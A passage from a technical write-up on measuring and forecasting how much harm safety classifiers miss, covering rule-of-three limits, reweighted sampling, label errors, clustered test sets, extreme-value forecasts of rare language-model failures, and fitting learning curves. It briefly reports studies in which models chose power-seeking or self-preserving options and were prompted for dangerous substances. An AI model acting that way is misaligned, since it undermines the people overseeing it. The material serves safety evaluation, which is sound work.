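The estimated FNR is 40 out of 993, or 4%, but the zero in the bottom row is weak evidence. By the rule of three, up to 0.06% of that band could be harmful. That is about 5,900 inputs, which would raise the FNR to 86%. If the reviewer had found one harmful input in that band, it would have counted as nearly 2,000, and the estimated FNR would have been 68%. To show that the band held no more than ten harmful inputs, the builder would have to label about 3 million inputs, as many as in the random sample that the bands were meant to replace.

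*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies this problem in legal document searches, where lawyers need to know how many relevant documents a search missed. In one example, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and leaves 3,000 behind among 100,000 others, so its recall is 25%. An assessor reads 100 documents from each part. Over repeated samples, the estimated recall averages 31%. In about one sample in twenty, the assessor finds nothing relevant in the unretrieved part, so the estimate is 100%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own search a perverse incentive to read fewer documents.

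In simulations of legal searches, Webber found that standard 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true recall only 86% of the time. For one real search, the upper limit was an impossible 107%. Webber recommends a Bayesian method that adds roughly half a relevant and half an irrelevant document to each sample, then simulates the totals that could have produced it. Its intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time. He also found that using about 80% of the labels on unretrieved documents kept the recall interval close to its narrowest in the cases he tried, but made the estimate of precision worse.

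Marchant and Rubinstein give every input its own probability of selection instead of using fixed bands. They weight each label by one over that probability and update the probabilities as labels come in. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in six of their seven tests. The weights depend only on how an input was selected, so a builder can use one weighted sample to measure every classifier on the curve.

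The correction can be large. Mohl and colleagues tested a scanner they had built on a sample that included flagged transcripts at a much higher rate than unflagged ones. For one kind of flaw, the scanner had flagged 14 of the 20 verified positives, an apparent recall of 70%. Each of the six misses represented many more transcripts than each of the 14 detections, so reweighting lowered the recall estimate to 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%.

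Score bands work well for harm that the classifier nearly catches but help little with harm that it confidently scores as harmless. Harmful inputs from user reports or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) can show whether such cases exist, but not how common they are in traffic.

### Biased reviews and wrong labels

Many companies review only the inputs that a classifier flags. They then know only about the positives it caught, so its FNR appears to be zero. This also distorts comparisons with new classifiers. Suppose the old classifier catches 950 of 1,000 harmful inputs, and a new one catches 931 of those 950 and 40 of the other 50. The new classifier's true FNR is 2.9%, against 5% for the old one. But on the reviewed inputs, the new classifier misses 2% of the harmful ones and the old one misses none, so the better classifier looks worse. A company can correct this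 only by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged inputs.

Reviewers who know what the classifier decided can introduce a subtler bias. In Mohl and colleagues' study, the people who graded the test transcripts could see the scanners' output, but those who graded the development set could not. Seeing the output may have helped the test graders notice real flaws, but their grades were not fully independent of the scanners. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that long transcripts are hard to grade and that the human grades may contain undetected misses.

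Wrong labels matter most when the true FNR is lower than the labelling error rate. Suppose 2% of the test inputs labelled harmful are actually harmless, and the classifier correctly lets them through. Each one counts as a miss, so a classifier with a true FNR of 0.5% will have a measured FNR of about 2.5%. More training data can't bring the measured rate below 2%. The learning curve will level off there, and a forecaster could easily mistake that level for the lowest true FNR the classifier can reach.

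In a random sample of traffic, the problem is much worse. If 3 million inputs contain 300 harmful ones, a reviewer who wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless inputs as harmful will produce about 3,000 false positives. A second reviewer therefore has to check everything the first one marks as harmful. Checking only the classifier's apparent misses would mean fewer inputs to review, but it would remove only the errors that raise the measured false-negative rate.

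Reviewers who overlook harm lower the measured FNR. If a reviewer finds all 950 flagged cases in the running example but recognizes only half of the 50 missed ones, the FNR appears to be 2.6% instead of 5%. Mohl and colleagues account for overlooked flaws when they calculate how many transcripts someone must read without finding a flaw to conclude that fewer than 5% have one. A perfect reader needs about 60, as the rule of three predicts. A reader who notices 80% of flaws needs about 75, and one who notices half needs about 120. The adjustment divides the perfect reader's number by the share of flaws the actual reader notices, so that share must be known. Reviewers are likely to notice a smaller share than usual of a classifier's misses, since inputs that the classifier labels harmless may look harmless to people too.

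### Test inputs that resemble each other

All the intervals above assume independent test inputs. Real test sets often contain groups of similar ones, such as frauds by one gang or prompts written from one template. If a classifier misses one member of a group, it will probably miss others. With groups of m inputs and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes within a group, the variance of the measured FNR is larger than the binomial formula gives by a factor known as the design effect:

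1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of inputs by the design effect gives the number of independent inputs that would be equally informative. For example, 3,000 harmful prompts written from 76 templates average about 39 per template. If the correlation within templates is 0.5, the design effect is about 20, so the prompts are as informative as about 150 independent ones. If the classifier catches all 3,000, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the FNR of 0.1% for 3,000 independent inputs, but 2% for 150. At a correlation of 1, the whole set would be only as informative as 76 independent inputs.

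A correlation of 0.5 is high but plausible. Miller compared standard errors on three language-model tests with and without accounting for groups of related questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled, which implies about 0.3. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it rose by a tenth. The correlation among attack prompts from one template could be higher or lower than any of these, so the builder should estimate it from the test results. The estimate requires some misses, because the results from a classifier that catches everything give no information about whether its misses would cluster.

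Researchers often resample whole groups instead of applying the formula. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) did this for experiments on how language models play games, and its intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that ignored the groups. Resampling can't help when there are no misses, since every resample will also have none. Anglin found that formula-based intervals need a further adjustment for the number of groups, which matters when there are few. Each group should also stay together when the builder divides the data into training and test sets. If prompts from one template end up in both, the classifier can do well by recognizing the template, and the measured FNR will be too low for attacks it hasn't seen.

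### Forecasting failures too rare to count

Counting failures doesn't work when a test contains none but the system will face far more inputs in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these unseen failures in language models by replacing the yes-or-no outcome with a probability. If someone sends a model the same query many times, it may give a harmful answer on, say, one try in 10,000. The researchers call this share the query's elicitation probability. It can be measurable even if a single try would almost certainly look safe.

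Their method extrapolates from the riskiest queries in the test. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ becomes a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The score that only one query in n exceeds is then

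ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

where a is negative. In terms of the original probability, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 0.1%. Then −log p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Continuing the line gives about 0.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

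Jones and colleagues first tested the extreme-value method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but understates the chance of any harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the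 time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

In a second test, the researchers forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions under different instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller on questions where no instruction in the test set had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is where a forecast would be most useful. The errors there were 0.14 and 0.18. A third test used the forecasts to decide which of two models should generate red-teaming queries on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Where the two options differed by more than a factor of a hundred, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

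A classifier also produces a continuous score, so a builder could try to estimate how many harmful inputs fall below the threshold by extrapolating from how close the others come to it. Jones and colleagues did not test this. Their longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries, and they note that fitting only ten points makes the results sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

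Later methods estimate rare probabilities by changing how the samples are drawn. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights them to match the original, which can estimate a harmful-answer probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiply their probabilities. They say that estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 100,000 samples this way, compared with 10 million for direct sampling. But when they applied the method to attacks on language models, they needed labelled data to measure the precision and recall of their stand-in for a successful attack. Such methods reduce computation more than they reduce the need for labels, which builders measuring missed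 harm usually lack.

The extreme-value forecast also depends on later queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues state this assumption. They simulated adversaries who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real ones may adjust their queries in response to the model. They suggest building test sets from past usage and updating the forecast during deployment, which would make it less vulnerable to such changes. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve language models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and found that the estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

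## Why error often falls as a power law

A classifier is most likely to miss the kinds of harm that were absent from its training data. If a few kinds are common and many are rare, that alone can make the FNR fall as a power law in the amount of training data. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) shows this with a model that he thinks is probably the simplest one that can produce such a curve.

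### Types the classifier has never seen

In Hutter's model, every input belongs to a type, and all inputs of one type have the same correct label. The learner memorizes the label of each type in its training data. It is always right about the types it has seen and always wrong about the others.

For rare harm, suppose each type is one kind of harmful input, such as a single fraud script, and the classifier treats anything unfamiliar as harmless. It then misses exactly the harmful inputs whose type wasn't in its training data. Harmless examples don't help it recognize new kinds of harm, so n counts only harmful examples here.

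Write p_k for the share of harmful inputs that belong to type k. A new harmful input is of type k with probability p_k, and all n training positives belong to other types with probability (1 − p_k)^n. Multiplying the two and adding up over the types gives the expected share of missed harm:

FNR(n) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n.

With K equally common types, every p_k is 1/K, and the sum becomes

FNR(n) = (1 − 1/K)^n ≈ e^(−n/K).

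This is an exponential decline, in which every K additional positives divide the FNR by about 2.7.

Types are rarely equally common, though. The frequencies of words in a text, for example, roughly follow Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency is proportional to a power of its rank. Suppose that the kth most common type of harm has the share

p_k = ζ·k^(−(1+β)),

where ζ makes the shares add up to 1 and β, which is positive, sets how quickly the types get rarer. A small β means that rare types make up a large part of the harm.

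A rough argument gives the shape of the curve. After n positives, the classifier has probably seen the types that make up more than 1 in n of the harm, and probably hasn't seen most of the rarer ones. The type on the boundary has a share of 1/n, so its rank is (ζn)^(1/(1+β)). The types beyond rank k together make up a share of about (ζ/β)·k^(−β). Putting the boundary rank in place of k gives

FNR(n) ∝ n^(−β/(1+β)),

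which is a power law with exponent β/(1+β).

*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives a short proof of the same result that also gives the constant. The table uses it to compare three cases.

| Positives | FNR, 1,000 equally common types | FNR, β = 1 | FNR, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 6.9% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.2% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 17% |
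| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.2% | 11% |

When β is 1, the exponent is 0.5, and halving the misses takes four times as many positives. When β is 0.25, the exponent is 0.2, and it takes 32 times as many. A builder with 1,000 positives would need 4,000 in the first case and 32,000 in the second. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a builder who found them by random sampling would have to label 40 million or 320 million inputs.

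Progress is slow because most new positives belong to types the classifier already detects. If a builder could label one example of each of the 1,000 most common types, the FNR for β = 1 would be 0.06% instead of 2.2%. In this model, removing duplicates or choosing examples cleverly could not lower the FNR further, and reaching 0.06% would require a list of types that no builder has.

Novikov works out the best mix of training examples for a builder who does know the types and their shares. In his example, four types make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the inputs. With only two training examples, drawing them in those proportions leaves 42.5% of inputs uncovered on average, while giving each type an equal chance leaves 56.2%. With 20 examples, drawing in proportion leaves 2.4% uncovered and equal chances leave only 0.3%. He also finds that when the budget is small, the best mix leaves out the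 rarest types. A builder might use this to divide red-teaming effort among known kinds of harm, but it doesn't help with unknown ones.

### What the model leaves out

Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning. Its main omission is generalization between types. A classifier that has learned one version of a scam will usually catch close variants, but Hutter's learner must see each variant separately. He notes that the formula still nearly holds if each type is a group of similar inputs, provided the groups are fixed in advance. More plausibly, the groups depend on how much data the classifier has, which would change the exponent. Hutter therefore doesn't know whether the relation between β and the exponent holds outside the model.

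The assumption that one example is enough to learn a type matters less. If the classifier needed five, the boundary would move from 1 in n to about 5 in n, which would raise the FNR at every n but leave the exponent the same.

The model also assumes infinitely many types, but a real list may be finite. Hutter tested this with the word frequencies of a book in which more than half the distinct words appeared only once. The learning curve for classifying the words was close to a power law at first, then fell faster because the vocabulary was finite. If harm has a finite number of types, a forecast based on a power law would eventually overestimate the error. That conclusion assumes the shares p_k stay fixed, which they won't if an adversary picks types the classifier hasn't seen.

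### Rates from learning theory

Learning theorists also derive power laws from assumptions about the family of classifiers and how cleanly the classes separate. Novikov collects the main results. The rates below apply to the part of the error above the floor, and the last column shows what they imply for labelling.

| Condition | Error falls like | Labels needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| A clear gap separates the classes | e^(−γn), for some constant γ | A fixed number more |
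| Some classifier in the family is perfect | 1/n, ignoring a logarithm | 2 times as many |
| No classifier in the family is perfect | 1/√n | 4 times as many |
| The learner assumes only that the answer varies smoothly with d features | n^(−2s/(2s+d)), where s measures smoothness | 64 times as many if s = 1 and d = 10 |

The 1/n rate essentially comes from rearranging Juba and Le's formula, which shows that n positives keep the FNR below about d/n. When every classifier in the family makes some errors, the learner has to compare their error rates to find the best one, and the random noise in those rates shrinks only as 1/√n. Rates between 1/n and 1/√n are possible, depending on how many inputs have labels that are close to 50/50.

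Error can fall exponentially when the classes are far apart. Viering and Loog describe a result by Cover and Hart about the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. If two equally common classes lie far apart, this classifier errs only when all n training examples come from the wrong class, so its error is 2^(−n), or about 0.1% after ten examples. Choosing which examples to label can also make error fall exponentially, if each label is guaranteed to remove a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty.

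Hutter notes that a model with a fixed number of parameters normally gives a rate of 1/n or 1/√n once the examples far outnumber the parameters. Researchers usually measure smaller exponents than these in neural networks. He conjectures that explaining these smaller exponents requires data of unlimited complexity, such as an endless supply of rare types. The smoothness assumption also leads to small exponents, because the learner needs examples from every region of a space with many dimensions. With 100 features and s = 1, halving the error would take about two quadrillion times as many labels. Neural networks do far better, which Novikov attributes to real problems breaking down into simpler parts.

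These rates don't determine the shape of an actual learning curve. Most of them are upper limits for the worst possible distribution of inputs, and Viering and Loog point out that the worst distribution may differ at each n. A learning curve follows a single distribution, so it can fall much faster than the limit. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet (2020) kept the distribution fixed and found only three possible rates: exponential, 1/n, and arbitrarily slow. The family of classifiers determines which one applies. This result assumes the best possible learner and a family that contains a perfect classifier, and a builder can rarely confirm these conditions. Hutter's learner can be arbitrarily slow, because there is no limit to how much of the harm may lie in rare types.

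### Where the floor comes from

With enough data, Hutter's learner makes no errors, but the error of most real classifiers levels off above zero. Viering and Loog give a simple example, due to Peterson. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input at position x belongs to the first of two classes with probability x and otherwise to the second. As data is added, the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier levels off at one third. Even a classifier that knew the probabilities and always guessed the likelier class would be wrong a quarter of the time. The overlap between the classes therefore accounts for 25 percentage points of the error that remains, and the nearest-neighbour method accounts for the other 8 or so.

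A small or simple model can raise the floor in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, a 2021 work on vision and language tasks, the error of a model of fixed size followed an approximate power law in the amount of data, but only over part of the range. Novikov quotes a common formula for neural networks with M parameters:

error = c₀ + A/M^r + B/n^b.

More data shrinks only the last term, so the error of a model of fixed size cannot fall below c₀ + A/M^r. For large language models, he cites an r of about 0.34. With that exponent, making a model ten times as large would cut the error from limited capacity by more than half.

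Overlap between the classes is harder to remove. Suppose, in the running example, 40 of the 1,000 harmful inputs are chemistry questions that look exactly like 100,000 questions from students. Flagging every question of this kind would raise the FPR to about 1%, ten times the limit of 0.1%. Even if all the permitted false alarms were on these questions, the classifier could flag only a tenth of them. It would then miss about 36 of the 40 harmful ones, so the FNR would be at least 3.6%. More labels wouldn't help, but more context, such as the rest of the conversation, might.

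An ambiguous policy makes the harmful and harmless classes overlap, even where the inputs themselves may be separable. If the rules don't settle whether a story that describes a crime counts as harmful, reviewers will label nearly identical stories differently, and no classifier can match all their labels. Clarifying the rules lowers the error floor, but someone then has to relabel the old examples.

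Random labelling errors in the training data mostly make error fall more slowly. If 10% of the labels for some type are wrong, a learner that copies one label is wrong 10% of the time, while one that takes the majority of five is wrong about 0.9% of the time. In Hutter's analysis, noise adds a term that shrinks as 1/√n or 1/n, depending on how error is measured, and doesn't change the exponent from the rare types. Error levels off above zero only because he also measures it against noisy labels. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because additional labels repeat them, as when reviewers always mark one kind of fraud as harmless.

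A curve can also flatten temporarily and appear to have reached a floor. Hutter notes that types with very different frequencies can produce separate phases of decline. Suppose that ten equally common types make up 90% of the harm, and 1,000 equally rare ones make up the other 10%. The FNR would be 9.9% at 100 positives and 9.0% at 1,000, so a builder might conclude that the floor is about 9%. But the FNR would fall to 3.7% at 10,000 positives and nearly zero at 100,000.

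### What measured curves look like

Much of the current interest in power laws for neural networks goes back to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). The paper reports learning curves for six models in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, with power laws in all four fields. The exponents were usually between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data at 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07. The exponent depended mostly on the field, while changes to the model's design mainly shifted the whole curve up or down.

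Viering and Loog are cautious about this evidence. Hestness and colleagues didn't compare the power law with other formulas or report how well it fitted. They had to adjust the model's size and settings carefully for each amount of data to get a power law, and it broke down on small datasets, where the networks did little better than guessing. They also didn't measure the FNR of a rare-harm classifier at a fixed FPR, so a builder shouldn't assume their exponents apply to one.

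Other learners have produced learning curves of other shapes. Viering and Loog describe an experiment in which Cohn and Tesauro trained neural networks on four artificial problems. The error fell exponentially on the two problems with binary features and as a power law on the two with continuous features, although it wasn't always clear which curve fitted better. For decision trees, Frey and Fisher found that a power law fitted best on 12 of 14 datasets. Brumen and colleagues compared a different set of formulas on 121 datasets and found that an exponential with a floor fitted best on 64 and a power law with a floor on 13. Viering and Loog conclude that a power law is only a good candidate, even for neural networks.

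A good fit also doesn't show why the error is falling. Novikov shows that a power law can result from rare types, from a mixture of strong and weak patterns that a model learns at different speeds, or from averaging over learners that improve at different rates. The three curves are practically impossible to tell apart, so a builder who sees a straight line on logarithmic axes can't conclude that the remaining misses are unseen types without reading them. The same formula appears in research on assembly and repair work, which Novikov treats as independent confirmation. But both derivations start from the same assumption about frequencies, so their agreement supports the mathematics more than the assumption.

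### Curves that get worse

All the formulas above describe error that falls steadily, with each additional example helping less than the one before. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, checked how often this is true. Their database covers 32 learning methods on 265 datasets, with each point on a learning curve averaged over 25 training runs, and they based their main analysis on a carefully selected subset of 72 datasets. On 9.9% of the curves, the error rose significantly at some point as the training set grew. On 11.5%, improvement sped up where it should have slowed down. At least one of these faults appeared in 14.9% of the curves, almost twice the share in an earlier version of the database.

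Their significance test could produce up to 5% false detections, so some of these faults may be noise. But the test corrects strictly for the many comparisons along each curve, and a slightly less strict correction raised the total to 19%. The faults also made forecasting harder. When Yan and colleagues fitted a power law to the curves, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large on curves that got worse as on those that didn't.

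A builder can avoid much of this by choosing a suitable method. Across all 265 datasets, the share of faulty curves was 1.5% for both single decision trees and CatBoost, which combines many trees. Logistic regression's share was 5.3%, a rate barely distinguishable from false detections. The share was 27.9% for a basic neural network and 74.3% for TabNet, a more elaborate network that the researchers suspect was designed for larger datasets. Standardizing the features largely fixed the basic neural network's curves but made little difference to most methods. The study ran the methods on tables of data with default settings and measured the overall error rate. Its results are therefore more relevant to payment records than to conversations, and they don't show how often FNR curves would be faulty at a fixed FPR.

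Viering and Loog explain two of the ways in which error can rise as training data is added. In one, called peaking, the error rises to a maximum and then falls. This often happens to linear classifiers fitted by least squares when the number of training examples is close to the number of features. At that point, the classifier depends heavily on directions in which the data barely vary, and small errors in estimating those directions have large effects. A linear probe that takes 4,000 activation values as input could therefore get worse as its training set approaches 4,000 examples, counting both classes. Regularization, which penalizes large weights, can remove the peak if the builder tunes it well.

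In dipping, the error rises and never recovers. This can happen when no classifier in the family fits the problem exactly and the training procedure minimizes something other than the error being measured. Dipping could plausibly affect rare-harm classifiers, because builders usually train them to reduce average loss over all examples and then judge them by their FNR at a low FPR. A larger training set could reduce the average loss while raising the FNR at that FPR.

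Novikov proves that in his version of the unseen-types model, the curve can get worse only if the learner forgets something or the distribution changes. Yan and colleagues drew their training and test sets from the same data, so a changing distribution can't explain what they found. Forgetting is possible even though each classifier is trained from scratch, because one trained on more data may fail on inputs that an earlier one got right. One remedy that Viering and Loog describe is to keep the old classifier until a new one does significantly better on separate validation data. This makes a decline unlikely, but it can slow improvement, especially when the harm is so rare that the builder has few positives to test on.

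## Fitting a learning curve and extrapolating it

No formula fits every learning curve, so a builder forecasting one has to measure several points, fit more than one formula, and check how well each predicts points left out of the fit. The points also have to be comparable, because a difference in tuning or threshold between two training sizes can be mistaken for an effect of the extra labels.

### Measuring the points

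The builder first decides what n counts. The number of positives is usually the best choice, because positives are scarce and largely determine the FNR. *Logistic regression models for patient-level prediction based on massive observational data* (2020) measures its datasets by the number of medical events they contain, which is the same approach. If every training set has the same ratio of negatives to positives, counting all the examples multiplies n by a constant, which changes the scale a of a power law but not its exponent or floor. If the ratio varies between sizes, the two counts give curves of different shapes. At the end, the builder converts positives into labels by multiplying by the number of labels it takes to find one positive. That number is 20 if the labeled examples come from a filter whose output is 5% harmful.

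The training sizes should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, for example 100, 200, 400 and so on up to 6,400. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, the six smaller runs together take less time than the largest.

The builder draws several training sets at each size. Partin, Brettin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines*, split each dataset at random 20 times into training, validation and test data. From most splits they took ten training sets of increasing size, each containing the one before, as happens when a project gradually collects more data. One curve took 200 training runs, and they used the median error at each size. The spread between draws is a less reliable measure of sampling noise near the top of the range. A builder with 6,400 training positives can draw many different sets of 400 but only one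 of 6,400, so the largest size will seem to have no sampling noise.

The builder then tunes the training settings, such as the learning rate, separately for each size. Johnson, Anderson and colleagues measured how much this matters for a fast text classifier in *Predicting accuracy on large datasets from smaller pilot data* (2018). They tried 1,079 combinations of settings at each of 13 training sizes and used the results from the small sizes to forecast the error on the full dataset. The table shows their typical (root-mean-square) forecasting error on four document collections, as a share of the true error.

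| Data used for the forecast | Tuned once | Tuned at every size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 15.1% | 9.9% |
| Up to 50% | 3.2% | 2.0% |

Training settings that suit a large training set can work badly on a small one. This raises the error at small sizes and makes the curve look too steep, so a plain power law fitted to it underestimates the error at larger sizes.

Next, the builder resets the threshold for each classifier and counts its misses on the shared test set. Classifiers trained on 400 and 6,400 positives may score inputs on different scales, so a single threshold would give them different FPRs. Tuning requires separate validation data, because picking the best of many settings on the test set would make every point on the curve too low.

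### Fitting the number of misses

A common shortcut is to take logarithms of n and the measured FNR and fit a straight line by least squares. Viering and Loog point out that this doesn't minimize the error in the original units. The shortcut works especially badly when misses are few, because a change from 2 misses to 1 moves the logarithm as far as a change from 200 to 100, although the smaller change could easily be luck. Zero has no logarithm, so the builder has to drop any point without misses or invent a value for it. Dropping these points biases the curve upwards, because it removes only the luckiest results. With 300 test positives and a true FNR of 0.5%, tests with at least one miss have an average measured FNR of 0.64%.

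A binomial likelihood avoids these problems by working with the counts. Suppose a classifier trained on nᵢ positives misses kᵢ of N test positives, and the formula gives an FNR of f(nᵢ) at that size. The builder chooses the constants in f that maximize

Σ [ kᵢ ln f(nᵢ) + (N − kᵢ) ln(1 − f(nᵢ)) ].

When there are no misses, the first term disappears and the second is roughly −N·f(nᵢ). With 300 test positives, a curve that passes through 1% at that point scores about 3 units worse than one at zero, while a curve that passes through 0.1% scores only 0.3 units worse. A test with no misses therefore pulls the curve down without forcing it to zero. The fit also correctly gives more weight to points with many misses.

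The binomial formula accounts only for random variation in the test set. Five classifiers tested on the same 1,000 positives don't provide 5,000 independent results, so the builder should enter their average number of misses out of 1,000, not their total out of 5,000. The random choice of training examples adds more noise, usually most when the training set is small. Smith, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2018), in *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications*, describe an earlier warning by Mukherjee and colleagues that this noise can seriously distort a fitted power law.

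Researchers deal with this by giving larger training sets more weight. Johnson and colleagues weighted each run by n/[e(1 − e)], where n is the training size and e the error rate, and generally got better forecasts than with equal weights. Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*, found that weighting reduced the average error of a power law with a floor from 0.78 to 0.44 percentage points on a set of film reviews. Partin and colleagues also removed the smallest training sets, where their models did little better than guessing. They chose the cut-off by eye. A builder who does this should check whether a different cut-off would change the forecast.

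### Five formulas through three points

Suppose the true curve is

FNR(n) = 0.02 + 2n^(−0.5),

which has a floor of 2%. The builder doesn't know this and measures the FNR at 400, 1,600 and 6,400 positives. To leave luck out of it at first, let the measurements be exactly right: 12%, 7% and 4.5%.

A pure power law through the first and last points has an exponent of ln(12/4.5)/ln(16), or about 0.35. At 1,600 positives it predicts an FNR of 7.3%, close to the measured 7%. It predicts that the FNR will reach the 1% target at about 450,000 positives. At 20 labels per positive, a builder who relied on this fit would pay for 9 million labels and get a true FNR of 2.3%.

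The table compares this forecast with those of four other formulas, each of which passes exactly through all three points.

| Formula | FNR(n) | Positives for 3% | Positives for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | a·n^(−b) | 20,000 | 450,000 |
| Broken power law | a·n^(−b), with a different a and b above 1,600 | 23,000 | 720,000 |
| Power law with floor | c + a·n^(−b) | 40,000 | Never (floor 2%) |
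| Hill curve with floor | c + (s − c)/[1 + (n/m)^g] | 47,000 | Never (floor 2.3%) |
| Exponential with floor | c + a·e^(−n/m) | Never (floor 4.5%) | Never (floor 4.5%) |

In the Hill curve, s is the FNR with no training data, which is 99.9% for random guessing at an FPR of 0.1%. The constant m is the number of positives that takes the FNR halfway from s to the floor, and g sets how steeply the FNR falls. For large n, the curve nearly matches a power law with a floor and an exponent of g. The Hill curve can also fit the flat stretch at very small n, where a power law would give an FNR above 100%.

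The builder can't choose between these forecasts by how well each formula fits. A formula with three adjustable constants can often pass exactly through three points whether or not it is right, so the builder needs measurements at more training-set sizes than the formula has constants. Even then, the formula that best fits the measured curve may not be the one that best predicts its continuation, a distinction that *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) makes.

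Viering and Loog describe a comparison by Gu and colleagues in which the power law with a floor extrapolated best overall. In the most extensive comparison Viering and Loog review, two four-constant formulas did better on large datasets when there were enough points to fit. One of these, the Morgan-Mercer-Flodin formula, is algebraically a Hill curve with a floor. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) fitted four one-constant formulas to probe errors, and a Hill curve was the best of them.

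Broken power laws are useful when a classifier improves at different rates on small and large datasets. *A meta learning approach to predicting performance and data requirements* describes a data collection policy based on one. In the paper's main example, the policy reached the target in two rounds of collection with 1.2 times the data needed, compared with 12 times for an ordinary power law. A broken power law's extra constants make it hard to fit to a handful of points, though, and it has no floor unless the builder adds one.

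### Why 1,000 test positives can't reveal the floor

Real measurements include random error. The next table compares the true curve with the pure power law and gives the margin of error (two standard errors) for a test set with 1,000 positives.

| Training positives | True FNR | Pure power law | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 12% | ±2.1 points |
| 1,600 | 7% | 7.3% | ±1.6 points |
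| 6,400 | 4.5% | 4.5% | ±1.3 points |
| 25,600 | 3.3% | 2.8% | ±1.1 points |
| 102,400 | 2.6% | 1.7% | ±1.0 points |

Of the three measured sizes, the curves differ only at 1,600 training positives, where the expected number of misses is 70 on the true curve and about 73 on the power law. The standard error is 8 misses. With a separate test set for each size, the builder would need about 35,000 positives in each for the bend in the true curve to be as large as two standard errors. A shared test set would need fewer, about 6,000 if each classifier misses only inputs that those trained on less data also missed. Finding 6,000 positives by random sampling at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 60 million labels.

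The estimated floor is just as uncertain. When each training size is the same multiple of the one before, a power law with a floor shrinks the excess over the floor by the same factor each time. For measured rates y₁, y₂ and y₃, this means (y₁ − c)(y₃ − c) = (y₂ − c)², so

c = (y₁y₃ − y₂²) / (y₁ + y₃ − 2y₂).

With miss rates of 12%, 7% and 4.5%, the estimated floor c is 2%. If the last classifier missed 40 of the 1,000 test positives instead of 45, c would be −0.5%, and the builder would conclude that there was no floor. If it missed 50, c would be 3.7%. Differences of five misses could easily arise by chance.

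Fixing the exponent makes the estimate much more stable. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) reports that fixing it at 0.5 and fitting only the three largest training sizes led to conclusions about image classifiers similar to those from fitting the whole curve. In the example, this would reduce the standard error of the floor from about 4 percentage points to about 1. But the result depends heavily on the assumed exponent. If the true curve were the pure power law, with an exponent of 0.35 and no floor, this method would still give a floor of about 2%.

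### Checking the forecast and solving for labels

To test a formula, the builder fits it to results at the smaller training sizes and checks how well it predicts performance at the largest ones. The held-out sizes should extend about as far beyond the fitted ones as the forecast will extend beyond the data, since predicting one doubling correctly is little evidence that the formula will predict the next five. If the formula passes, the builder refits it to all the points.

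This test can also miss the problem. In the example, a power law through the first two points predicts an FNR of 4.1% at 6,400 positives, or 41 misses in 1,000. The true expected number is 45, which differs by less than one standard error, so the wrong formula would usually pass.

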